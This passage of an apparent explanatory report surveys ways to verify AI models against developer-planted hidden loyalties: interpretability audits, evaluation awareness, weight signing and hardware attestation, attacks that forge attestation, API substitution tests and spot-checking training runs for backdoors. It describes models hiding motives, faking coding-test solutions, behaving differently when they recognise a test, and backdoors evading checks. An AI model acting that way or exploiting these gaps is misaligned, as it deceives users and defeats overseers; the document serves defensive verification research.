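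The researchers had an AI auditor use this tool on the model from the 2025 experiment. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read a text that linked the habit to known biases of reward models.

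The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time on a model with many visible oddities. Success also depended on where in the network the activations came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took them from just before the middle. When they tried a later point, the texts mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them.

The texts can also be false. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can catch that error by rereading the conversation, but can't check an invented claim about the model's motives that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many texts and seeks independent evidence before fully trusting them. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the tool generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads.

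### White-box and black-box tools compared

White-box access does not guarantee a better audit. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator, the small Claude Haiku 4.5, examine each AuditBench model 16 times with each of several tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box methods that used a helper model to generate varied prompts, raised the rate to between 52% and 58%.

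White-box tools raised the average from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess. Averages across all the tools ranged from 51% for the easiest group of models to 22% for the hardest, so a method that works well on one laboratory-made model may fail on another.

The white-box tools sometimes found the right evidence, but the investigator did not always use it well. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user raised specific legislation. On one of them, the investigator succeeded 1 time in 16 without a sparse autoencoder and 8 times in 16 with one, because the tool drew its attention to concepts such as AI governance. In another case, the autoencoder picked out programming-contest problems, a strong clue that the model was faking solutions to coding tests,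 but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. More capable investigators may make better use of the same evidence. A tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22%.

Even these success rates overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. It had ten guesses, while an auditor who accuses a developer of planting a loyalty needs to be right the first time. Every model in AuditBench also had a hidden behaviour, so the scores do not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

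A clean result from such an audit should lower an auditor's suspicion only slightly. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and the audit never flags a model that has none. A clean result lowers that estimate to 2.2% if the audit detects 58% of hidden loyalties, and to 3.9% if it detects 22%. An audit that detects none, like the questions at levels 1 to 3 in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, leaves the estimate at 5%.

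### Models that recognise a test

A disloyal model may also behave well during an audit because it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and a model can have it without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for it with natural language autoencoders and found signs of it in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations with users.

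These figures are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all eleven, so auditors can improve their chances by copying the style of real users. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied depended partly on signs that the situation was real, which may help explain why Petri so rarely provoked it.

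Black-box methods may become less effective as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team is turning towards safety work with nearer-term benefits, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. People who read the models' answers and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey wants better white-box monitoring for this reason, but does not yet consider the tools that translate internal activity into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

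## Checking that the model being served is the model declared

A developer could pass an audit by submitting a clean model while serving users one that favours a candidate. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) therefore recommend regular checks that the hashes of served models match those of approved ones, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

The full check has six steps:

1. The developer hashes the weights that the auditor has examined.
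2. The developer signs the hash, so that nobody else can issue one in its name.
3. The developer enters the signed hash in a public log that accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete old ones.
4. The company running the model loads the weights inside protected hardware, which stops even the server's operator from altering them unnoticed.
5. The hardware produces a signed report of what it has loaded.
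6. The user's software, or an auditor, compares the report with the log.

Signing and logging are established practice for ordinary software, and some model publishers began signing in 2025. Protected hardware is also in commercial use, though mainly to keep users' data private.

### Signing and logging the weights

A large model consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends a single signature over a manifest that lists every file with its hash. To verify a copy, the recipient checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. A computer that hashes two gigabytes a second needs about eight minutes for a terabyte of weights, or less if it hashes several files at once.

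The developer signs the model's files with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key approved exactly those files. CoSAI wants developers to sign a model as soon as they finish training it, because an insider could alter it before publication. Other parties can add their own signed statements, so an auditor could certify that the model with a given hash passed certain tests.

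A developer could still sign two models and show the auditor only one. A public log makes that harder to hide. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording model signatures in the log run by Sigstore, a project that already does this for open-source software. People who download a model could then be sure of getting the same version as everyone else.

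The idea comes from web security. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Engineers responded by creating public logs of certificates. The logs do not prevent false certificates, but website owners can search them for certificates they never requested.

Such a log makes tampering visible by hashing its entries, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. Anyone who saved an earlier final hash can demand a short proof that the current log contains all the earlier entries unchanged. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The log's operator might show different versions to different people, so independent monitors need to compare the final hashes they receive.

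*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing models, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). NVIDIA has used the format for all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025, according to its article *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models, on signing models automatically during upload. Adoption of signing has been low elsewhere. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, the best-known sharing site, used the site's older signing option.

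Someone who downloads a model can hash the files and compare the hashes with those in the manifest. A chatbot's users never receive the files, so they need another way to learn which weights produced their answers.

### How hardware reports what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps other software out. On a cloud server it usually protects a virtual machine, a self-contained computer that runs as software. The hypervisor, the program that manages the server's virtual machines, can start and stop the protected one but should not be able to read or change its memory.

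Remote attestation is the process by which this hardware proves to someone elsewhere what it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and *C8s* (2026) describe the main parts for servers that run AI models. A check that also covers the weights could work like this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its software, from the firmware and operating system to the program that will serve the model.
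2. The graphics chips, which do most of the model's calculations, produce a signed report that they are in their own protected mode.
3. The serving program hashes the weights as it reads them and refuses to continue unless the hash is on the approved list.
4. The user's device sends a random number. The processor puts this number in its report, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
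5. The device checks the signatures, the random number and the software's hash, and sends the user's question only if everything is correct.

The processor verifies which program is running, and that program identifies the weights, so someone must inspect the program. If it hashed the approved weights but answered from a different file, the hardware would still correctly report the program's hash.

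A user has to trust four parties:

| Party | What the user trusts it to do | What would reduce the need for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Build sound hardware and sign only genuine keys | Reports from two makers' chips |
| Company housing the servers | Not tamper with the machines physically | A host independent of the developer; inspections |
| Author of the serving program | Answer only from the weights the program has hashed | Published code that outsiders can inspect and match to the reported hash |
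| Signer of the approved list | List only models that auditors have examined | A public log; a second signature from the auditor |

Physical tampering is a particular problem when the concern is a hidden loyalty. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the chip maker AMD's version of the technology, explains that one company usually owns the server and runs the hypervisor. The design treats that company's software as untrusted but assumes the company will not attack the chips. A developer with its own data centres would be that company, and it may also be the party the verifier doubts. If the developer rents servers instead, it would need the cloud company's help to tamper with them.

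Protection slows a model modestly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA chip, with and without protection. Protection reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 word fragments a second, and by 15% with a single request. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main obstacle, because providers must install suitable hardware and agree to offer attestation.

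### Apple's public log and the IETF draft

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, is the closest precedent in wide use. Apple described the design in *Private Cloud Compute* in 2024. An Apple device encrypts a request so that it can be read only by servers whose attested software matches a release in a public log.

Apple also requires that an attacker be unable to single out particular users, a rule that would matter for hidden loyalties too. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 servers run an altered model. An auditor who checks 300 servers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server. But if the company can steer chosen users to the 100 altered servers and auditors to the rest, the auditor will find none. Having each user's own device check the server before every request avoids this problem.

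In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so that no single vendor can vouch for compromised software alone. Apple promises to publish all the software in executable form for inspection. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Apple (2026) has also published a report with Ernst & Young on its controls for setting up these servers.

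Apple built this system to protect privacy. Apple alone decides which software its devices accept, though outsiders can see in the log what it has approved. To adapt the design to guard against hidden loyalties, a developer would have to include the model's weights in the check and let an outside auditor approve them.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes signing every stage from the training data to the answer. Each signed record contains the hash of the previous one. With every answer, the user would receive a signature covering the question, the answer, the time and the hash of the weights. Sharif, who works at a security company, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. It is an individual draft, not an IETF standard, and its expiry date was October 2, 2026.

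The draft would create useful evidence, because a developer that signed a false record could not later deny signing it. But most of the signatures come from the developer's own keys, and a signed list of training data does not prove that those data produced the weights. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who obtained the provider's main key could forge the whole chain.

### Testing a service without special hardware

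Most people who use a model over a network have no attestation to check, so researchers have tried to identify models from their answers. These researchers mostly worry about companies that charge for an expensive model but answer some questions with a cheaper one. Testers usually compare the service's answers with those from a copy of the claimed model that they run themselves. This works for models with public weights, and a regulator that held a copy of a private model could do the same.

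The simplest test, asking the model what it is, does not work well. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family and maker, but they gave reliable details about size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make a model claim to be another model.

Legitimate changes make the comparison harder. Many services use quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and money. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell four models' answers from those of their quantised copies, and the programs were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. A statistical comparison of the answers also did no better than chance when a fifth of them came from a quantised copy. Testers can't require identical text either, because even with settings that should remove randomness, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those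 from the researchers' own copies across 100 questions. Differences in hardware and software were probably the cause.

A tester can learn more from log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each word, but providers decide whether to release them. Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 providers in March 2025 and found that four released none and the others released only a few for each word.

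Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

Here sₜ is how surprising the word fragment at position t is under the claimed model, Hₜ is the average surprise at that position under the same model, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. An answer from the claimed model should usually have a z near zero. An answer from another model may contain several words that the claimed model would rarely produce, which would move z away from zero.

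Honest services use different settings, which shift the scores of all their answers together. The test first adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, so that the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if the count is higher than nearly all honest configurations would produce.

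Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 apparently honest services, and it wrongly flagged each one in at most 6.9% of audits. They also simulated services that answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees.

The closest substitute, the previous release of the same model, was the hardest to detect. When it replaced the new release, audits detected it 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with longer ones. With longer answers, audits detected a copy of the previous release on the developer's own platform at most 7% of the time, even when the copy answered a quarter of 400 requests. A service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, although it may have been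 using the right weights.

These tests are good at catching a company that saves money by substituting a noticeably different model. A hidden loyalty would be much harder to find. The disloyal models in Lamerton and Roger's study made almost the same word-by-word predictions as the originals in ordinary conversation, so a disloyal copy would probably resemble the approved model more closely than a previous release does. A developer could also use the disloyal copy very rarely. If it answered one conversation in 10,000, a batch of 200 random requests would have a 2% chance of including any of its answers, and the test by Mei and colleagues needs at least six unusual answers to flag a service.

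Providers may also recognise test requests and send them to the declared model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) warns of this risk with specially constructed questions, which is a good reason to use ordinary ones.

### Quantised copies, routing and updates

Attestation works better with legitimate changes, because the developer can approve several versions and list each hash. CoSAI asks for a new signature whenever someone quantises or fine-tunes a model. Sharif's draft would also link each quantised file to the original and record how much each layer's weights had changed. An unusually large change in one layer could indicate tampering.

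Auditors should test the quantised version if that is what users get. Sharif cites research in which attackers altered quantised models that still passed standard security checks, with a success rate of 88.7%. Approving the full-precision original would not have covered those changes.

Many services also route each question to one of several models, perhaps a small one for easy questions and a large one for hard ones. A statistical test must then allow for a legitimate mix of models, and the tester needs a copy of each. An attestation report can identify the model that answered, but someone still has to inspect the program that chooses the model. That program could send undecided voters to a particular model even if every model's hash is on the approved list.

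A developer that offered two models at three levels of precision and updated them weekly would log 312 hashes a year. No auditor could thoroughly examine that many versions, and any update could introduce a loyalty. The log would still show that the weights had changed since the last audit, so the auditor could ask why and compare the new version with the old one.

### Attacks on protected hardware

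WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all published in 2025, are physical attacks on trusted execution environments. Each used an interposer, a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also worked with the newer type and against Intel's and AMD's latest protections. TEE.fail also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics chips, because that attestation relies on the main processor. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a cheap, three-minute attack that also requires control of the server's operating system.

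*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a weakness in how current processors encrypt memory, which chip makers can fix only by changing the hardware. It also notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, because both attacks require someone to install a device on the machine.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device that uses $159 worth of parts and takes minutes to install. The researchers used it to forge attestation on Intel's system, so that a virtual machine running an attacker's software presented the hash of a trusted one. An attacker needs physical access to the server only once, briefly, and can do the rest in software. The paper lists data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to get that access.

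Guards protect a data centre from outsiders, but a developer that owns the building can let its own technicians in. At DDRop's price for parts, equipping 100 servers would cost about $16,000, which would not deter a large company. The technicians would be a greater risk to the company, because any of them could report what they had done.

Some attacks require no special device. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior, an attack on AMD's protection that someone who controls the hypervisor and the server's start-up software can carry out using an ordinary component such as a graphics card. In laboratory tests, researchers made a malicious virtual machine report the hash of a harmless one. AMD lists a firmware fix from August 2026 but planned to send server makers the necessary update only in December. A verifier should reject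 reports from servers that have not installed such fixes.

A user can also receive a genuine report and still be wrong about where a message is going. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research in which a user's device checked a legitimate server but sent its encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected Private Processing, Meta's system for WhatsApp.

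Attestation is therefore strong evidence that the declared model is running when the suspect is an employee who can change a model remotely but cannot touch the servers or their start-up software. It is much weaker evidence when the suspect is a developer that controls the whole data centre. A verifier who doubts the developer should want the servers in someone else's building or under independent inspection.

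### Files and code outside the hash

A hash covers only the files someone chose to include. In a conference talk, the security researcher Das (2026) described an extra component for a Cisco security model with 8 billion weights. The component activates only on a hidden phrase, and it passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison. It is 136 kilobytes, less than 0.001% of the model's size, assuming two bytes per weight.

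Attestation can also miss settings. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* describes a flaw in Apple's system, since fixed, that allowed unauthorised changes to files during start-up. Attestation covered the installed software but not some of the configuration files. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that model-sharing sites present a similar difficulty because they mix weights with code that runs when someone loads the model.

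The system prompt belongs on the list too. Banerjee and Aarne warn that someone could swap the prompt for one containing the password that activates a backdoor. A hardware report that included the prompt's hash would also have shown readers in July 2025 that Grok was not using the prompt xAI had published.

The check is complete only if the manifest lists every file that can affect an answer and the serving program blocks anything unlisted.

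### Disloyal weights with a valid hash

The imaginary assistant would pass a complete check. Its developer could hash, sign and log the disloyal weights, load them in protected hardware and serve them to everyone. The developer would not need to swap models, because the bias depends on what the user says and not on which server answers. CoSAI states that a signature does not guarantee fairness, and Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors.

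If users' devices accept only a model whose hash matches that of the audited model, the developer cannot pass the audit with a clean model and then serve a disloyal one, unless it can defeat the check itself. To serve disloyal weights, it would have to give the auditor those same weights.

Everyone would also be using the same model, so if a journalist or a rival candidate's staff discovered the bias, the finding would apply to every user, and the developer could not blame it on an unapproved copy. If the developer later replaced the weights, the new hash would either appear in the log or fail the check.

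Auditors could also re-examine the same weights years later with better tools, using the logged hash to confirm that nobody had altered them. Somebody would have to keep a copy of the weights, because the log contains only hashes. California's SB 53 does not require developers to do so.

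## Spot-checking a declared training run

A hash can show that users and auditors have the same weights, but not how the developer made them. To check that, a verifier needs a training transcript, which records the data in the order they were used, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier can load one checkpoint, train on the data listed next and compare the result with the following checkpoint. If the developer of the imaginary assistant used undeclared examples about its favoured candidate in that stretch of training, the verifier's weights should differ from the saved ones.

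Repeating an entire run like this takes as much computing power as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every model's training would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repeat only a small part of a run and still catch a dishonest developer.

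### Proof-of-learning and the false proofs against it

The idea began as a way to settle who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wanted to help developers prove that they had trained a model that someone else had copied. They also wanted to help companies that pay others to do part of the training check that the work was honest. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data went into each step. A verifier repeats some of the steps and compares the results with the log. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent a training history. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training honestly.

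The scheme had two weak points. Graphics chips rarely give exactly the same weights when they repeat a training step, so the verifier had to accept any result within a tolerance. The verifier also checked only the largest updates in each pass through the data to save work, assuming that a fake history would contain big jumps.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, published the first false proofs. Their more practical method invented checkpoints so close together that every step fell within the tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this worked only when the verifier's settings were loose, for example with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%. Fang's team, which included all seven people who wrote the original proposal, also built false proofs that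 took less computation and worked across many settings. These exploited the tolerance and the rule about large updates, which let a cheat decide which steps the verifier would check. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better theory of how training behaves.

A developer hiding a loyalty is also harder to defend against than a thief, who wants to avoid the cost of training. A proof of training is good enough against a thief if faking it costs more than doing the training. But the developer has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay again to hide part of it.

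### How the 2023 protocol works

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. The procedure should convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights, even if the prover has plenty of time and computing power to construct a lie. They divide the run into segments, each covering the training between two checkpoints. The developer hands over the transcript, and the verifier takes four steps:

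1. Check that the last checkpoint is the model in question, which a hash can tie to the model that users get.
2. Hash the training data, derive the random seed from the result, and confirm that this seed gives the declared starting weights and data order.
3. Test every segment cheaply, using about 1% of its data, for signs that the model learned from those data. Look as well for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's performance on text held back from training.
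4. Retrain the segments that look suspicious, plus some chosen at random.

Retraining is the decisive test. Call the checkpoints at the start and end of a segment Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, and call the verifier's own result Ŵᵢ. The error is:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The numerator is the distance between the verifier's result and the developer's. The denominator is the average distance the weights travelled in the two versions of the segment. Dividing by it puts all segments on the same scale, since weights move much further in some parts of training than in others. If the weights travelled 10 units in both versions and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, ε, chosen so that honestly reported segments almost always pass.

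The cheap test relies on the fact that a model fits best the data it has just seen. Each update changes the weights so that the current examples become easier to predict. Later updates serve other examples and partly undo the change. Choi and colleagues measure how well a model with weights W has memorised an example d like this:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-back text − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so M is high when the model predicts d better than text it never trained on. If the transcript is accurate, M for a segment's data jumps at the checkpoint that ends the segment, then slowly declines. If the developer invented that checkpoint or trained on other data, M does not jump.

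Later work on larger models supports this. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40 fine-tuned versions of public models with 1 to 12 billion weights. For each version, they measured the correlation between how well it predicted the base model's training texts and the order in which the base model had seen them. In all but six cases, chance would produce a correlation that strong at most about once in 100 million tries.

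The same result shows a limit of memorisation tests. Other people had trained these models further, and the trace of the original data remained. A verifier who finds such a trace can conclude that the model was trained on the declared data, but can't rule out training on other data.

### Why the verifier must check the random choices

Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data. A developer free to choose the starting weights or the order of the data could use that freedom to make a false history look genuine. Choi and colleagues remove most of it by computing the random seed, s, from the data:

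s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins items end to end. The developer picks r, a 32-bit number, so it can run several experiments on the same data. Public formulas then turn s into the starting weights and the data order.

Changing one comma in one document changes the seed and therefore the entire order of the training data. The developer can't tailor a document to the point in training when the model will read it, because editing the document moves that point. It also can't train on one dataset and later declare a slightly cleaner one. The cleaner dataset would imply a different order, and the memorisation test would show that the model had not learned the data in that order.

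Random choices also matter because a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with them alone. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but secretly controls the random numbers. It keeps a key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details. Even if the bank examines the whole program and all the training data, it has no efficient way to distinguish the program from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

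This theorem covers two simple kinds of model. Classifiers built on random Fourier features pass the data through fixed random functions and learn how to combine the results. The other kind is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the result extends to other popular training methods, and reversing a loan decision is much simpler than favouring a politician in conversation. But the theorem means that a verifier cannot, in general, rule out a backdoor by confirming the data and the code.

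Backdoors that enter only through poisoned examples are easier to uncover in principle. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model learns the trigger condition only from the responses paired with the training texts. If ordinary training can learn the condition from such examples, a defender can learn it too by running the same training on as many examples as the attacker used. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights are consistent with this argument.

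The defender in Kaneko's proof has the weights and examples that do and don't trigger the backdoor. A real auditor may have no such examples, and finding them may be the hardest part. Still, the result shows that a verifier should be most careful about training randomness and direct changes to the weights, which is how the cryptographically hidden backdoors Kaneko discusses entered. A verifier can look for both by checking the seed and retraining segments of the run.

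The developer can influence the hash-derived seed by trying different values of r or making trivial edits to the data until it gets a seed it likes. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the randomness, or that several parties could generate it together, in which case only one of them needs to be honest. In the 2023 protocol, the developer could publish a hash of its data before receiving r from the verifier, so that it would get only one seed.

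### Which false transcripts the tests caught

Choi and colleagues tested their protocol on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They then simulated four kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | What the researchers did | What gave it away |
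|---|---|---|
| Glued runs | Joined the beginning of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints | Filled a gap with blends of two real checkpoints | No sign that the model had just learned the declared data |
| Missing data | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Too many declared examples that the model had not memorised |
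| Added data | Trained on undeclared data as well, within one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by retraining |

The new tests take about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. The verifier measures the loss on four samples, each the size of 1% of the training data, and measuring loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text (4 × 1% × ⅓). Retraining would add another 5.6% for each of the 18 segments the verifier retrains.

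Some of these tests work better on larger models. The test for missing data gave useful estimates for GPT-2 and for models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for one with 70 million. Memorisation was also clearer in the larger models, although it tended to weaken near the end of training.

Added data is the main concern with a hidden loyalty, but the memorisation test doesn't help here because a verifier can't test whether a model remembers a document that the developer never handed over. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also found that the test could not reliably detect additions. In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% of program code to a single segment. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, so the verifier knew where to look, and retraining confirmed the mismatch. Retraining also exposed an addition of about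 3% on the model with 70 million weights.

### Why a small backdoor can escape

A segment of the GPT-2 run contains about 491 million tokens, so the smallest addition tested on that model, 5%, was about 25 million tokens. A backdoor can need far fewer tokens. The 250 poisoned documents mentioned earlier, at 1,150 tokens each, total 287,500 tokens, which is about 0.06% of the segment and about 85 times fewer than the smallest addition tested.

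Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with small additions, so it "cannot yet detect copyright violations or spot inserted backdoors". The method also can't detect attacks that change the weights only slightly.

Retraining the right segment might not be enough, because the effect of 250 documents could be smaller than the tolerance. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) showed in *SciCheck* that a loose tolerance can hide faked training steps. They trained small models, with at most 500,000 weights, and re-ran segments of 50 steps. For an image classifier, honest repetitions varied so much that the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%. In one false transcript, the trainer had done only the first 35 steps of a segment and faked the other 15. The segment passed because its error of 58% was below the tolerance of 65%.

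*OVIG* (2026) compares several checks by calculating how much a cheat could alter training while staying within each check's limits. On a model with 4 billion weights, the attack succeeded 86% of the time under limits based on proof of training data, but never when the verifier compared the weights after every step. The comparison tested only the limits, not the complete protocols, but it suggests that checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would let a cheat alter training considerably.

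The best remedy is to eliminate the noise. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses software settings that make each training step produce identical results on matching equipment. All 2,100 steps replayed, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, matched to the last bit. A verifier who can do this needs no tolerance for small differences, and should be able to detect even one undeclared document if they re-run the step that used it.

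### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a training run has 10,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 200 of them at random (2%). If the developer altered one segment, the verifier has a 2% chance of picking it. If the developer altered 150, the chance of picking at least one is about 95% (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰).

More generally, if a share s of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For a 95% chance, the verifier must re-run 29 segments if 10% are false, 299 if 1% are false, and 2,995 if 0.1% are false. These numbers hardly depend on the length of a long run, so spot checks can catch widespread cheating by re-running only a small fraction of it.

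Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula by faking parts of training runs and re-running ten segments of each. When 10% of the run was fake, between 31% and 49% of the false runs passed, while the formula had predicted at most 35%. When half was fake, none passed. In some runs, they also changed the labels of 10% to 50% of the examples. The checks caught all of these runs because the changed labels affected every segment.

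A hidden loyalty may affect very few segments of a training run. The 250 poisoned documents would fit into a single GPT-2 training step, which holds 491,520 tokens, though putting them all in one step might not have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if only one segment were altered, their spot check would pick it 1.5% to 12% of the time. According to Xia and colleagues, a verifier who checks ten steps of a 200-step run has a 5% chance of picking the altered step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of picking at least one if there are ten.

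If the 250 documents were spread over 250 of the 10,000 segments, a verifier who re-ran 2% of the segments would almost certainly pick at least one that had been altered. But each altered segment would contain only one undeclared document, which would be about 0.0002% of the segment's tokens if the segment was as large as a GPT-2 segment. With an ordinary tolerance, the verifier would probably miss it. Exact replay solves that problem, but it doesn't help the verifier find a single altered segment among thousands.

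### Choosing which steps to check

A verifier might do better by looking for suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved, and gave most of the checks to the top 15%. They kept some checks random. They compared this method with purely random sampling, using enough checks in each to have at least a 90% chance of picking an altered step.

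The ranking helped when the cheat had quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. With five altered steps, the verifier needed 12 checks instead of 37, and the audit took 49% less time. With ten altered steps, it took 67% less. But when the cheat had skipped five updates, none of them ranked in the top 15%, so the audit needed 46 checks and took 38% longer than random sampling. Xia and colleagues also set these numbers using their knowledge of the cheating, which a real verifier would not have.

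A few documents about a politician, mixed into a large batch of ordinary text, might not noticeably change either measure. Verifiers should therefore choose a good share of their checks at random. They also shouldn't rely on a rule the developer can predict, as the false proofs against proof-of-learning showed.

The developer has to commit to the whole transcript before learning which segments the verifier will check. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if the verifier announces a fixed number of checks one by one during training, the developer will know when the last has passed and can cheat safely from then on. In the full design by Xia and colleagues, the provider seals the complete record before a public source of random numbers determines the checks. Their prototype instead generated the random numbers locally after the sealing.

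The verifier must also confirm that the segments form one continuous run. Otherwise, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a trainer could submit honest segments from one run and the final model from another. The hash of the weights at the end of each segment should match the hash at the start of the next, and the final hash should match that of the served model's weights. These comparisons take almost no compute, so the verifier can make them for every segment.

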